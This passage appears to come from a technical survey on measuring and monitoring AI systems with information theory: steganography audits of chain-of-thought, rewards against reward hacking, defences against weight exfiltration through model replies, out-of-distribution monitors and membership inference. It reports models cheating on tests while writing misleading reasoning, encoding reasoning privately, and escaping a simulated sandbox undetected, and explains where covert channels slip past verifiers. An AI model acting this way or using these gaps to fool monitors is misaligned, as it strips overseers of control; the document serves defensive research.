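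Rot13 changes letters but not digits. When the sentinel had to answer a maths problem, enciphering the words made almost no difference, because the digits still gave the solution. The team then planted remarks such as "I am in evaluation mode" in some of the reasoning and asked whether a text contained one. The gap on this question rose sharply as more words were enciphered.

The amount of hidden text matters much less than how useful it is for answering the auditor's question. A single bit can produce a large gap if it decides the answer, and a long message about something else produces none. An auditor who asks about the wrong thing will therefore find no gap. Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues suggest using a set of questions, each tied to a particular threat.

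A text can also carry a code and have no gap. In one experiment, a model summarised loan applications, then decided each one from its summary alone. In the biased data, English applicants were always rejected and Welsh applicants were always accepted. The training penalised any mention of nationality, and the model learned to write gloomy summaries for English applicants and cheerful ones for Welsh applicants. It reached about 90% accuracy, against 70% for the legitimate rule of comparing income with expenses.

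The untrained version of the model, acting as sentinel, predicted the loan decisions from these summaries just as accurately, at 88%, and the gap was negative. By this definition the summaries were not steganographic, because any capable reader could pick up the tone, but the discrimination was still real. A gap of zero or less shows only that, in the test, the text helped the receiver no more than it helped the sentinel to answer the auditor's question. The model may still be doing something wrong, or hiding information relevant to another question.

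The readers can also cause errors. The definition refers to the best reader in each class, but the experiments only prompted particular models. If the sentinel performs below its ability, the gap is too large and may raise a false alarm. The gap is too small if the receiver underperforms, perhaps on purpose because it recognises the audit. A less capable sentinel can also produce a positive gap, which is a reason to try several sentinels. The audit would miss a message whose effects come later.

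Anthropic has used a different test for encoded reasoning. According to Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues, the company paraphrases a trained model's reasoning and fine-tunes the base model on each version. If the base model learns more from the original version, the exact wording may have carried hidden information. But a paraphrase can leave a code intact or drop a step of the reasoning, so either result is hard to interpret.

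### The most that reading the reasoning can add

The steganographic gap compares two particular readers. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, calculate how much any monitor could gain from the reasoning. Let $X$ be the prompt, $Z$ the reasoning, $O$ the output and $Y$ a property of the output, such as whether a program cheats on its tests. The uplift $\delta$ is the accuracy of the best possible monitor that reads the prompt and the reasoning, minus the accuracy of the best one that reads only the prompt. They prove that

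$$0\le\delta\le\sqrt{2\,I(Y;Z\mid X)}.$$

Here $I(Y;Z\mid X)$ is the mutual information between the property and the reasoning once the prompt is known, in nats. The upper bound takes four steps:

1. The best monitor picks the most probable verdict, so its accuracy is the average of the largest probability. The uplift is the average difference between the largest probability with the reasoning and the largest without it.
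2. That difference is at most the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities.
3. By Pinsker's inequality, this sum is at most the square root of twice the KL divergence between them.
4. An average of square roots is at most the square root of the average, and the average KL divergence here is the mutual information.

If a yes-or-no property has even odds and the reasoning lets the best monitor be right 80% of the time, the mutual information is 0.28 bits, or 0.193 nats. The bound allows an uplift of 62 points, while the true uplift is 30. Step 2 is looser than necessary. Probability added to one verdict has to come from the others, so the largest probabilities can differ by at most half the sum. Using half the sum gives a bound of $\sqrt{I/2}$, or 31 points here.

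If the reasoning contains no information about the property, the uplift is zero. A monitor also can't benefit unless the reasoning contains information about the output. The property depends only on the prompt and the output, so

$$\underbrace{I(O;Z\mid X)}_{\text{about the output}}=\underbrace{I(Y;Z\mid X)}_{\text{about the property}}+\underbrace{I(O;Z\mid X,Y)}_{\text{about the rest of the output}}.$$

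The left-hand side, the information shared between reasoning and output, can be large while the first term on the right is zero. For example, a reader can learn a lot about the code from reasoning that discusses variable names and program layout, but may learn nothing about whether the code cheats. Shared information is therefore necessary for monitoring to help, but not sufficient.

Real monitors fall short of the best possible one in two ways. They may misjudge what output the reasoning will lead to, which Anwar, Bakker and colleagues call the information gap, or they may fail to recognise cheating even when they can see the output coming, which they call elicitation error. They expect the second to dominate for current models. (A model that monitors itself has no information gap.)

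### Rewarding informative reasoning

The same paper turns this mutual information into a reward for training. For each prompt $x$, the model writes 16 chains of reasoning $z_1,\dots,z_{16}$, each followed by an output. The estimate for output $o_i$ is

$$\hat I_i=\log\pi(o_i\mid z_i,x)-\log\frac1{16}\sum_{k=1}^{16}\pi(o_i\mid z_k,x),$$

where $\pi$ is the probability under the model being trained. The first term is the log-likelihood of the output after its own reasoning. The second is the logarithm of its average likelihood after all 16.

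Suppose an output has probability 1/2 after its own reasoning and 1/30 after each of the other 15 chains of reasoning. The average is 1/16, and the estimate is 3 bits. If the output had probability 1/2 after every chain, the estimate would be 0, because reading its own reasoning would make no difference. The highest possible value is 4 bits, since the output's own reasoning is one of the 16 in the average. Training uses the estimate per token of output, scaled and capped, and does not require labels for which outputs involved cheating.

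The experiments gave a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters opportunities to cheat. In the coding task, the model saw two tests and earned its reward by passing them, while a third stayed hidden. Cheating meant passing only the visible tests. In the mathematics task, the grader accepted the correct answer or any negative number, and the instructions hinted at this. To make sure the coding model would try cheating, the team first fine-tuned it on examples. Another Qwen model monitored the reasoning without seeing the output.

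| Reward during training | Coding: cheated | Coding: monitor right | Maths: cheated | Maths: monitor right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task score | 95.7% | 92.5% | 99.1% | 31.9% |
| Task score and monitor's approval | 72.0% | 28.5% | 96.9% | 6.4% |
| Both of these and the information reward | 11.9% | 88.9% | 1.3% | 94.3% |
| Honest solutions only | 7.0% | 92.1% | 2.6% | 90.2% |

When only the task score was rewarded, the coding model cheated nearly every time and its reasoning revealed the cheating. The maths model wrote reasoning that looked genuine and then gave a negative number, although nothing in its training rewarded fooling the monitor. Rewarding the monitor's approval made the reasoning more misleading in both tasks. The information reward lowers the score for misleading reasoning, because innocent reasoning is a poor predictor of a cheating answer.

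The monitor's accuracy depends on how often the model cheats. After training with the information reward, a monitor that approved everything would have been right 88% of the time in coding and 99% in maths. The high figures in the third row are therefore weak evidence that the monitor would catch the remaining cheats. The fall in cheating is much stronger evidence that the reward works. A separate model also graded how fully the reasoning explained the answer. In coding, the reasoning scored 2.6 out of 4 after training with the information reward, compared with 0.8 after training on the task score alone.

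Results were weaker on a third task, translating mathematical statements into the formal language Lean 4. The reward depended only on whether the translation compiled, so the model could cheat by writing something trivial. Adding the information reward cut the cheating rate from 98% under monitor pressure to 26%, but the monitor's accuracy was only 51%, lower than if it had approved everything.

The model solved fewer problems honestly with the information reward than with a reward that counted only honest solutions: 71% compared with 78% in coding, and 19% compared with 24% in maths. Those figures come from well-chosen settings. When the information reward was too strong, a smaller model's reasoning became very simple, and it often failed to write code at all.

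The estimate isn't a reliable measure of the amount of information either. On the maths task, its average was negative for the first two kinds of training, but mutual information can't be negative. The team divided by the length of the output and sampled with altered probabilities, and either step could explain the negative averages.

### Copied answers and private codes

A model could make its output predictable by copying it into the reasoning. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues expected this to be uncommon, because a model's output is not fully determined while it is still reasoning. Comparing with other chains of reasoning also reduces the problem, since an answer that appears in all 16 adds nothing to the score.

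In coding, the complete output never appeared in the reasoning. Maths derivations normally end by stating the answer, so there it appeared in 76% of cases, compared with 84% after training on honest solutions. In Lean 4 it appeared in 53% of cases, compared with none after honest training. The researchers describe these copies as drafts, which the model typically began a little over halfway through its reasoning and sometimes corrected. Deleting the copied passages changed the monitor's accuracy by at most 1.5 points in any task, so copying doesn't explain the results.

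The researchers also tested a larger model, GPT-OSS-120B. When they told it in its instructions that the evaluator favoured reasoning that made the answer predictable, the share of texts with at least two copies of the answer rose from 4% to 55%. A judge model found an open attempt to exploit the reward in only about 1% of cases. The researchers conclude that current models don't seem to game the reward, but the jump in copying makes that conclusion less secure for models that can work out how they are scored in training.

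A more serious weakness is that the estimate uses the model's own probabilities, so reasoning in a private code that only the model can read still earns a high score. To test this, the team rewarded a 3-billion-parameter model for solving equations while making the monitor predict that its answer would be wrong. Without the information reward, the model left out steps but still got nearly 60% of the answers right, while the monitor rejected almost everything.

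The team then ran the training five times with the information reward. In one run, the model stopped trying to fool the monitor. In three others, it partly fooled the monitor, for example by including mistakes that it ignored in its answer. In the fifth, it produced heavily encoded reasoning that got the highest information score, but it failed at the equations.

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues suggest computing the likelihoods with another model, such as the monitor, so that unreadable reasoning would receive little reward. This is close to adding a sentinel. The information reward measures how much a reader who knows the code gains, while the steganographic gap subtracts from this the gain of a reader who doesn't know it.

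### Reasoning that never reaches the page

Both methods require the model to write down its reasoning. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, which reports that several properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than AISI expected.

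One of these changes is that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports the institute's figures for mathematics. Without written working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with a limit of about 6 minutes for earlier models.

Better prediction appears to be part of the cause. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models with lower perplexity after their initial training on text reason better without a chain of thought. If a model can reach its answer without writing out its reasoning, the reasoning it does write may contain little information about the output, in which case the bound on the uplift falls towards zero.

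Monitors would have to rely more on actions. In the institute's weakest simulated sandbox, an enclosure that limits what a model can do, the monitor saw only actions. A pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 without its safeguards refused to attempt an escape in 64% of runs. When it tried, it got out without triggering an alarm 45% of the time, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The monitor still caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated steps.

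## Limiting what leaves a model's servers

An attacker who controls a model's server can hide messages in the model's replies, whatever the model is doing. The most valuable data to send out this way is the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model without its developer's permission or safeguards.

The weights of a large model fill terabytes. A thief who can't carry a hard drive out of the building has to send them over the same network connection that carries the model's replies to users. Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* (2024) points out that the size of the weights gives the defender an advantage. If only 10 gigabytes can leave the data centre each day, a thief can't take more than that in a day by any method.

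But an upload limit has to be high enough to let ordinary replies through. In *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights*, Rinberg (2026) roughly estimates that OpenAI's models write a terabyte of text a day, and that a leading model's weights are about the same size. On those figures, an upload limit would delay a theft by about a day.

### Flagging output that doesn't read like text

Karvonen (2024), in *Using an LLM perplexity filter to detect weight exfiltration*, proposed filtering all data leaving the servers by its perplexity under a small language model. Raw weights sent as tokens would look like gibberish, so their perplexity would be high. The scoring can happen after replies are sent, so it need not slow the service.

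Such a filter can be useful even if it makes many mistakes. Karvonen puts the size of GPT-4's weights at 2 terabytes. If 1 gigabyte a day left the servers without any filtering, the weights would take 2,000 days to leave. If the operator let through 100 megabytes of flagged replies a day, the weights would take 20,000 days. False alarms therefore matter much less here than in a filter that refuses users' prompts.

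These figures leave out the text that passes the filter. An attacker who controls the server can replace the random numbers that pick the tokens with a payload, and the replies will still be fluent. A counting argument limits how much data the replies can hide. Suppose the filter passes any text of $n$ tokens whose average surprisal is at most $s$ bits. Each such text has probability at least $2^{-ns}$ under the scoring model. Probabilities sum to at most 1, so at most $2^{ns}$ texts can pass, and choosing one of them conveys at most $ns$ bits. With a threshold of 5 bits per token, an attacker can hide at most 5 bits per token on average, compared with about 16 without the filter.

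### Compressing the output

A critic in the discussion below Karvonen's post objected that compressing text is better than filtering it. The small model can compress any text to which it assigns low perplexity, so the operator may as well compress it. The server would send the compressed bits, and an outside machine with the same model would restore the text. The operator could then lower the upload limit. A limit caps the number of bits whatever they contain, and engineers can enforce it more securely than a statistical test.

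The critic also said a reply could be compressed further if the server and the receiver shared in advance the random numbers used to pick its tokens. Without sharing, the compressed length is, on average, the entropy of the main model's output plus the KL divergence from the small model's probabilities. For the four-token source with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, and a small model that gives each token 1/4, the entropy was 1.75 bits per token and the divergence was 0.25. The entropy comes from the random numbers, so if both ends already had them, the server would in principle have to send only about 0.25 bits per token.

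One reply was that a filter still lowers the density of hidden data, because fluent text has less room for it, and that filtering works best when the attacker controls only some of the machines. An operator could also filter the text and then compress it. The counting argument supports this reply, though nobody in the discussion had measured the density. But a filter's threshold has to be above the surprisal of nearly all ordinary model outputs, and an attacker can use the gap between the average surprisal and the threshold in every output. An upload limit can leave a smaller gap because it can be set close to the average.

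*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026) measured how far a small model can compress chatbot conversations. Mistral 7B, an open model, reduced them to 18% of the size they would have if every token took the same number of bits. Add-ons trained on single topics, such as code or fiction, reduced them to 9%, or 10% when software had to choose the add-on from the prompt alone. On Rinberg's rough figures, theft would then take at least about 5 days without the add-ons and 10 with them.

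Operators can save more by changing the text. When Anthropic's Claude Opus rewrote its solutions to competition maths problems as briefly as possible, their compressed size fell from 7.3% to 3.9% of the original. In a more extreme version, Claude Haiku, a smaller model, drafts an answer, asks Opus ten yes-or-no questions about it, and revises the draft using the replies, so Opus sends only ten bits. This method corrected between 7% and 72% of the answers on problems that Opus could solve and Haiku couldn't, depending on the benchmark.

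The ten bits may have contributed little to that result. When Haiku answered its own questions, it scored within six percentage points of what it scored with Opus's help on seven of the eight benchmarks. Opus also had access to the correct solution, which it would not have in real use.

All these delays apply to a thief who sends the weights at full size. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a thief could compress them by a factor of 16 to 100 with little loss after some retraining, which would shorten every delay in proportion.

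### Replaying a reply with the same random numbers

Sharing random numbers would remove the entropy from what the server sends. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Prevent Model Weight Exfiltration*, use the same idea to check replies. A language model picks its tokens using pseudo-random numbers, all of which follow from one starting number, the seed. The operator logs each prompt, reply and seed, and a separate trusted server, the verifier, checks a random sample of them:

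1. Run the same model once over the prompt and the reply together, which gives its probabilities at every position. This is typically 3 to 10 times faster than writing the reply, because the verifier can process all the positions at once.
2. Recreate the random numbers from the seed.
3. For each token in the reply, estimate how likely an honest server was to send it, given those probabilities and random numbers. Flag the token if this fixed-seed likelihood is below a threshold.

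One common way to pick a token is to lay the candidates side by side on a line from 0 to 1, each as wide as its probability, and choose the one where a randomly drawn number falls. With the four-token source, a draw of 0.6 selects the second token, which covers 0.5 to 0.75. That token has a surprisal of 2 bits for anyone who doesn't know the draw, but 0 bits for the verifier, who knows the draw and can rule out every other token. A server that sent the first token instead would pass a perplexity filter, because that token is the most probable, but it would fail the verifier's check.

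In practice the replay is not exact. Computers round off when they add numbers, so a sum depends slightly on the order of the additions. That order varies with the hardware and the number of requests a server is handling, so the boundaries on the line shift a little from run to run. If the draw were 0.7499, a tiny shift could change the honest choice from the second token to the third, and the verifier has to accept both. To do so, it centres a narrow bell curve on the draw and measures how much of the curve lies over each token's stretch.

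The experiments used a different method of picking tokens, which adds a random amount to each candidate's score and picks the candidate with the highest total. With this method, rounding matters when the top two candidates are nearly tied, which left about 2% of tokens uncertain.

Rounding is a bigger problem for compression than for verification. The encoder and decoder must use identical probabilities, and one small difference can garble the rest of a reply. The verifier scores each token given the logged text before it, so one mismatch doesn't affect the tokens that follow.

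### How much the noise can hide

Let $A_t$ be the set of tokens that the verifier would accept at position $t$. An attacker who chooses among them conveys at most $\log_2 |A_t|$ bits, so a reply that passes the check can hide at most

$$\sum_t \log_2 |A_t| \text{ bits}.$$

This holds for any method of hiding data. If 98 of 100 positions have one acceptable token and the other two have two each, the 100 tokens can hide 2 bits, or 0.02 bits per token.

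Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues measured the capacity on four open models, using 500 prompts from real chatbot users. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has 30 billion parameters, the capacity was less than 0.08 bits per token, under 0.5% of the roughly 16 bits that a freely chosen token can carry. That slows a theft by a factor of more than 200, so stealing a terabyte of weights through a terabyte of traffic a day would take over 200 days instead of one.

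The factor of 200 compares the check with no defence, when an attacker could send gibberish. Compressing replies to 9% of their size already slows the same attacker by a factor of 11, so the check improves on good compression by a factor of roughly 18. Most of that improvement comes from replaying the exact process that generated the text. The replay has to allow only for what this model could have produced from this prompt and seed, whereas a general model of text has to allow for every plausible reply.

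The paper gives two false positive rates for the result. The rate is $10^{-2}$, or one in 100, in the abstract and $10^{-2}$%, or one in 10,000, in the list of contributions. The smaller figure is probably correct, because the plots show the rate in percent. Both rates are per token. If the errors are independent, about 5% of harmless 500-token replies would contain at least one false positive at a rate of one in 10,000, and 99% would at one in 100.

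The false positive rate counts only "dangerous" tokens, which fail the likelihood test and also rank outside the model's top few candidates, for example the top eight. Tokens that fail only the likelihood test are "suspicious". The researchers added the ranking test because the likelihood estimate gave about 0.1% of honest tokens the worst possible score. But an attacker could send a suspicious token at every position, and a choice among eight candidates can carry 3 bits. The 0.5% figure therefore holds only if the operator also acts when suspicious tokens become too common. The researchers leave the operator to decide how many are too many.

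An upload limit works even if nobody is monitoring it, while the replay only detects a leak and depends on several other safeguards. The verifier and the logs must be secure, and the attacker must not be able to predict which replies the verifier will check. If 1% of replies carry hidden data, a random sample of 460 has a 99% chance of including at least one. The attacker also must not control the seeds, because a server that could try seeds until it got the token it wanted would pass every check.

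### Adding up evidence across replies

A patient attacker can keep each reply within the normal range of noise, so that the leak is detectable only over many replies. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, October 2026) describes a verifier that adds up the evidence across replies.

A mismatch is a token other than the one the seed prescribes. Depending on the model, 41% to 87% of harmless replies contained at least one, so checking only for the presence of a mismatch is not very informative. The verifier therefore also measures how far the prescribed token was ahead of the runner-up, because rounding often reverses a narrow lead but rarely a wide one. For each of seven minimum leads, it records whether the reply has a mismatch where the lead was at least that large.

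The researchers used 125 harmless replies to set the sizes and another 125 to find an upper estimate, $q$, of how often each event happens in harmless traffic. During monitoring, the verifier keeps a running score for each event, starting at 1. If the event has recently been happening at a higher rate $r$, the verifier multiplies the score by

$$\frac{r}{q}\ \text{ if it happens again,}\qquad \frac{1-r}{1-q}\ \text{ if it does not,}$$

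with a cap on how far one reply can move the score. These are likelihood ratios, so the logarithm of the score is a number of bits, as in the comparison of two models. If an event happens in 10% of harmless replies but has lately happened in 40%, another occurrence adds 2 bits of evidence and a reply without it subtracts about 0.6.

The verifier raises an alarm when the average of the seven scores reaches 200, or about 7.6 bits. On harmless traffic, the expected value of the scores doesn't grow, and the chance that their average ever reaches 200 is at most 1 in 200, however long monitoring continues. Allowing another 1 in 200 chance of a bad calibration brings the total false alarm probability to at most 1%. A rule that tests each token separately has no such guarantee, because even a tiny error rate per token will eventually cause a false alarm.

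The researchers tested the verifier on four models, with 1,000 simulated streams of 250 replies for each setting. Some attackers didn't know the seed. Those who did could therefore hide data only where two candidates were nearly tied.

| Model | Mismatched tokens in harmless replies | Median replies until alarm, attacker without seed | Fastest leak tested with seed, bits per token | Streams caught at that rate |
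|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.40% | 6 | 0.036 | 100% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.55% | 9 | 0.047 | 100% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 1.75% | 10 | 0.046 | 1.7% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1.65% | 14 | 0.030 | 0% |

The verifier caught every attacker who lacked the seed and raised no false alarms. For comparison, the researchers also tried raising an alarm at the first token that the earlier per-token test classed as dangerous. This rule caught none of these attackers, because they always chose from the model's top candidates, which the test classed as suspicious rather than dangerous. It also raised an alarm on 98.4% to 100% of harmless streams. The earlier paper had not proposed this rule, but the result shows that its per-token test needs a good method for combining scores.

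Attackers with the seed were harder to catch. On Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-32B, the verifier missed all or nearly all of the slowest leaks, those of 0.01 bits per token or less. On the other two models, both mixture-of-experts models, it missed almost every leak. Such models use only some parts of the network for each token, and a rounding error may change which parts they use. Their harmless replies contain more mismatches, which makes an attacker's mismatches harder to detect. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues caution that four models are too few to show that the mixture-of-experts design is the cause.

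The streams for each setting also came from a single pool of 250 replies, so the absence of false alarms is weaker evidence than 1,000 separate trials would be. The 1% guarantee holds only if the prompts, model and hardware stay as they were during calibration. If users start asking for different things, the operator may have to calibrate again.

The leaks that escaped detection are slow. At 0.03 bits per token, a service that sends half a trillion tokens a day would leak about 2 gigabytes a day, so a terabyte of weights would take nearly a year and a half to steal. If the thief first compressed the weights by a factor of 16, it would take about a month. Smaller secrets would leak much sooner. A 256-bit encryption key would take about 8,400 tokens at that rate, or some 30 replies of average length in the Qwen3-30B-A3B test.

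## Scoring novelty

A text can be new because it is unlike anything in a model's training data, because it is absent from that data, or because it expresses something both original and worth saying. Tomorrow's weather report is absent from today's training data but closely resembles it. A page of random letters is both absent from the data and unlike it, but expresses nothing worth saying. Researchers have used likelihood to measure all three kinds of novelty because new text often has higher surprisal than familiar text. But surprisal also rises for other reasons, and each use needs its own correction.

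### Inputs unlike the training data

Models are less reliable on inputs that differ from their training data, and developers can't foresee every situation where a model might misbehave. Out-of-distribution detection is meant to recognise unfamiliar inputs so that a system can decline to answer or alert a person. The obvious method is to train a model on normal inputs, then flag any input to which it assigns a low probability.

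*Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2018) found that this method failed badly on images. The researchers trained a model called Glow on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles, then used it to score photographs of house numbers from another collection, SVHN. Each image consists of 3,072 colour values. CIFAR-10 photographs not used in training had an average surprisal of 3.464 bits per value and house numbers only 2.389, a difference of about 3,300 bits per image. A detector that flagged the least likely images would therefore have flagged animals and vehicles before house numbers. Two other types of image model had the same problem. A model trained on house numbers did not assign lower surprisal to CIFAR-10 photographs than to house numbers.

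The split of log loss into entropy and KL divergence helps explain this. A Glow model trained on house numbers predicted new ones at 2.057 bits per value, so their entropy is at most about that. The CIFAR-10 model therefore used at least 0.33 extra bits per value on house numbers because its probabilities were wrong for them. But house numbers are simple images with low entropy, so the total was still lower than for photographs of animals.

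Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019), in *Input Complexity and Out-of-Distribution Detection with Likelihood-Based Generative Models*, confirmed that simplicity was the main cause. Their CIFAR-10 model gave its highest likelihoods to images of a single flat colour, which look nothing like its training data, and its lowest to random noise. When they simplified the noise by averaging it over larger and larger blocks, its likelihood rose steadily. Across 12 collections of images, the likelihoods from models trained on CIFAR-10 had a correlation stronger than −0.9 with compressed file size, so an ordinary image compressor would have ranked the images almost as the models did.

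Their correction subtracts the compressed size $L(x)$, in bits per value, from the surprisal:

$$S(x) = -\log_2 q(x) - L(x).$$

A higher score means a less familiar image. Suppose a photograph of a dog takes 3.5 bits per value under the model and 5 under the compressor, while a house number takes 2.4 and 3.2. Surprisal alone would rank the dog as less familiar. Subtracting the compressor's bits from the model's gives −1.5 for the dog and −0.8 for the house number, which reverses the ranking. The score is a likelihood ratio with the compressor as the reference model. It measures how much the model's knowledge of animals and vehicles helps with an image, compared with a general-purpose method.

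The correction raised Glow's AUC from 0.083 to 0.950 for distinguishing house numbers from CIFAR-10 images. It helped less with CIFAR-100, a collection of similar photographs of other subjects. There, the AUC rose from 0.582 to 0.736 for Glow and from 0.526 to 0.535 for a second model. Subtracting the compressed size removes differences in complexity, but CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 differ mainly in what the photographs show.

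### Unfamiliar conversations

Perplexity partly reflects how familiar a text is to a language model. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) reports that the perplexity of statements under OLMo correlated strongly with how often their word sequences appeared in OLMo's training data. The paper uses perplexity to measure unfamiliarity when testing how well probes, small classifiers that read a model's activations, still separate true statements from false ones after the wording changes.

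A language model can also take the place of the image compressor. *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector* (2024) proposes using the ratio between a text's likelihood under a fine-tuned model and its likelihood under the original model. With a model fine-tuned on legal documents, for example, the ratio would indicate whether a new document is a legal one. Many organisations already have both models, so they would not need to train another.

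Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, tested whether such scores help catch unforeseen misbehaviour. The usual safeguard is a guard model, which classifies conversations as safe or unsafe. Existing guard models were trained on so many examples of misbehaviour that it is hard to find any their training didn't cover. The team therefore trained its own guard models on data that left out seven kinds of failure, including jailbreaks, scheming, extreme flattery and lies about using software tools.

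The perplexity score is the average surprisal of a new conversation under a language model fine-tuned on safe conversations. A combined score adds this to the guard model's score, using a weight chosen without any of the unfamiliar examples. Another score measures how far a conversation's activations lie from those of safe conversations. The table gives results for a model with 9 billion parameters, with thresholds that flagged 1% of familiar, safe conversations.

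| Monitor | Average caught, seven failures | Jailbreaks caught | Extreme flattery caught | Hidden tool use caught | Harmless Swahili flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guard model | 38.8% | 46.3% | 49.9% | 2.8% | 0.0% |
| With perplexity | 43.1% | 61.1% | 58.6% | 0.1% | 10.9% |
| With activation distance | 44.8% | 64.7% | 53.8% | 8.5% | 98.4% |
| With both | 45.7% | 70.0% | 59.9% | 2.2% | 97.8% |

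Perplexity helped most when the unusual wording appeared throughout the reply, as it does in flattery. When a model hides what it did with a tool, only a few tokens may be odd, and averaging over the conversation dilutes them. The perplexity filters for prompts had the same weakness, and scoring a short window of text at a time reduced it.

The flagged Swahili conversations were unfamiliar but harmless, since they were translations of safe ones. When the researchers added 20 Swahili examples to the data for the activation measure, it flagged only 7.6% of the Swahili conversations and still caught as many failures. A developer could remove false alarms this way, but only after someone had checked that the unfamiliar conversations were harmless. The gain in detection was still worthwhile, since on a second family of models, the best combination built on a model with 1.5 billion parameters matched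 or beat a guard model about 20 times larger.

Perplexity did worse in a test on summaries. Hofmann, Huber and colleagues (2026), in *AP-OOD*, used a model trained to summarise BBC articles and tried to detect when it was summarising something else. The perplexity of its summaries gave an AUC of 0.83 for Reddit posts but 0.42, which is worse than chance, for articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. It averaged 0.64 over four sources, compared with 0.96 for a method that examines the model's internal representation of each token. Earlier researchers had noticed that a similar summariser sometimes responded to a CNN article with "All images are copyrighted". A stock sentence like that is easy to predict, which may be why the unfamiliar articles didn't produce high perplexity.

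### Texts the model has already seen

Membership inference is the attempt to find out whether a particular text was in a model's training data. It matters for copyright and for privacy, since a model may have learned from confidential records. It also matters for testing, because a good result may reflect memorization if the test questions were in the training data. This could also make an evaluation of dangerous abilities misleading.

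The simplest test predicts that a text was in the training data if its log loss is below a threshold, because training lowers the loss on the texts it uses. But some texts are easy to predict whether or not the model was trained on them. For *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2020), researchers generated 200,000 passages with GPT-2 and looked for memorised text among those with the lowest perplexity. Many of these low-perplexity passages just repeated a phrase such as "I love you", or counted from 1 to 100.

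The researchers therefore compared GPT-2's perplexity on each passage with a second measure. One such measure was the passage's compressed size under zlib, a common compression program. A repeated phrase compresses well, so its low perplexity no longer stands out. A random 128-bit identifier, by contrast, takes about 128 bits to encode, whether with a compressor or with a language model that has never seen it. If GPT-2 needs only a few bits, it must have memorised the identifier. Other comparisons used the perplexity of a smaller GPT-2, which has less room to memorise rare text, or GPT-2's perplexity on the same passage in lower case.

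The team checked 1,800 candidates and found that 604 were memorised, including 35 with random-looking strings and 32 with contact details. With the best combination of generation and ranking methods, 67% of the candidates were memorised, compared with 9% when passages were generated in the ordinary way and ranked by perplexity alone.

This method finds some memorised texts, which is easier than deciding about any text an auditor might choose. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, tried the harder task with far more computing power than an auditor is likely to have. Their attack works as follows:

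1. Collect twice as many texts as the model's training set contains, and train 128 reference models, each on a random half. About half of the reference models have then seen any given text.
2. Record the text's loss under the reference models that saw it and under those that didn't.
3. Check which of the two groups of losses the target model's loss fits better.

This corrects for the difficulty of each text. But when the target models trained on each text only once, as is common for large models, the AUC stayed below 0.7 at every size tested and was 0.553 for the largest model, which had 1 billion parameters. Repetition made the texts easier to detect. For a model with 44 million parameters, training twice on half as much data raised the AUC from 0.620 to 0.744.

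### Memorisation in bits

A model's capacity to store information helps to explain why these tests struggle. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, define the memorisation of a text as the number of bits that the model saves compared with a reference model. The reference model should be good at language in general, so that the saving leaves out anything a capable model could have worked out for itself. With $q$ for the model under study and $r$ for the reference model, they estimate it as

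$$\mathrm{mem}(x) = -\log_2 r(x) + \log_2 \max\{q(x),\, r(x)\}.$$

If a text takes 400 bits under the reference model and 250 under the model being studied, the studied model has memorised 150 bits of it. If the text instead takes 420 bits under the studied model, the amount memorised is 0, because someone with both models would use the shorter code. Morris and colleagues give the example of a training text that states the value of $2^{100}$. Encoding its 31 digits from scratch would take about 103 bits, but a reference model that can do the arithmetic needs few of those bits, so repeating the answer is little evidence of memorisation.

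The researchers measured how much a model can memorise by training small models on random tokens. Random data contain no patterns to learn, so a model can only lower its loss by memorising. Each string had 64 tokens drawn from a list of 2,048, so each token carried 11 bits and each string 704. As the researchers added strings, the total memorised rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. A model with 6.86 million parameters stored about 25 million bits, equivalent to some 36,000 strings. Storing each parameter in 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter. These figures are lower bounds, since the models might have stored more with better training.

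Morris and colleagues cite one of Meta's Llama 3 models, which has 8 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens. If the capacity per parameter is the same at that size, the model can hold about 29 billion bits, or 0.002 bits for each training token. Spread evenly, that is 2 bits for a text of 1,000 tokens. At 3.7 bits per token, the whole text takes about 3,700 bits, and a change in style or subject that added 0.1 bits per token would raise the total by 100 bits. No threshold on the loss can reliably detect a 2-bit saving against that variation.

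Morris and colleagues also fitted a formula that predicts the success of a loss-based test from the model's capacity and the size of its training set. They checked it on models with up to 1.5 billion parameters. At that size, the formula predicted F1 scores of 0.55, 0.75 and 0.95 for three training sets, and the measured scores were 0.55, 0.71 and 0.96. For models with at least 100 training tokens per parameter, such as the Llama model with almost 1,900, the formula predicts a score of 0.5, which they treat as random guessing.

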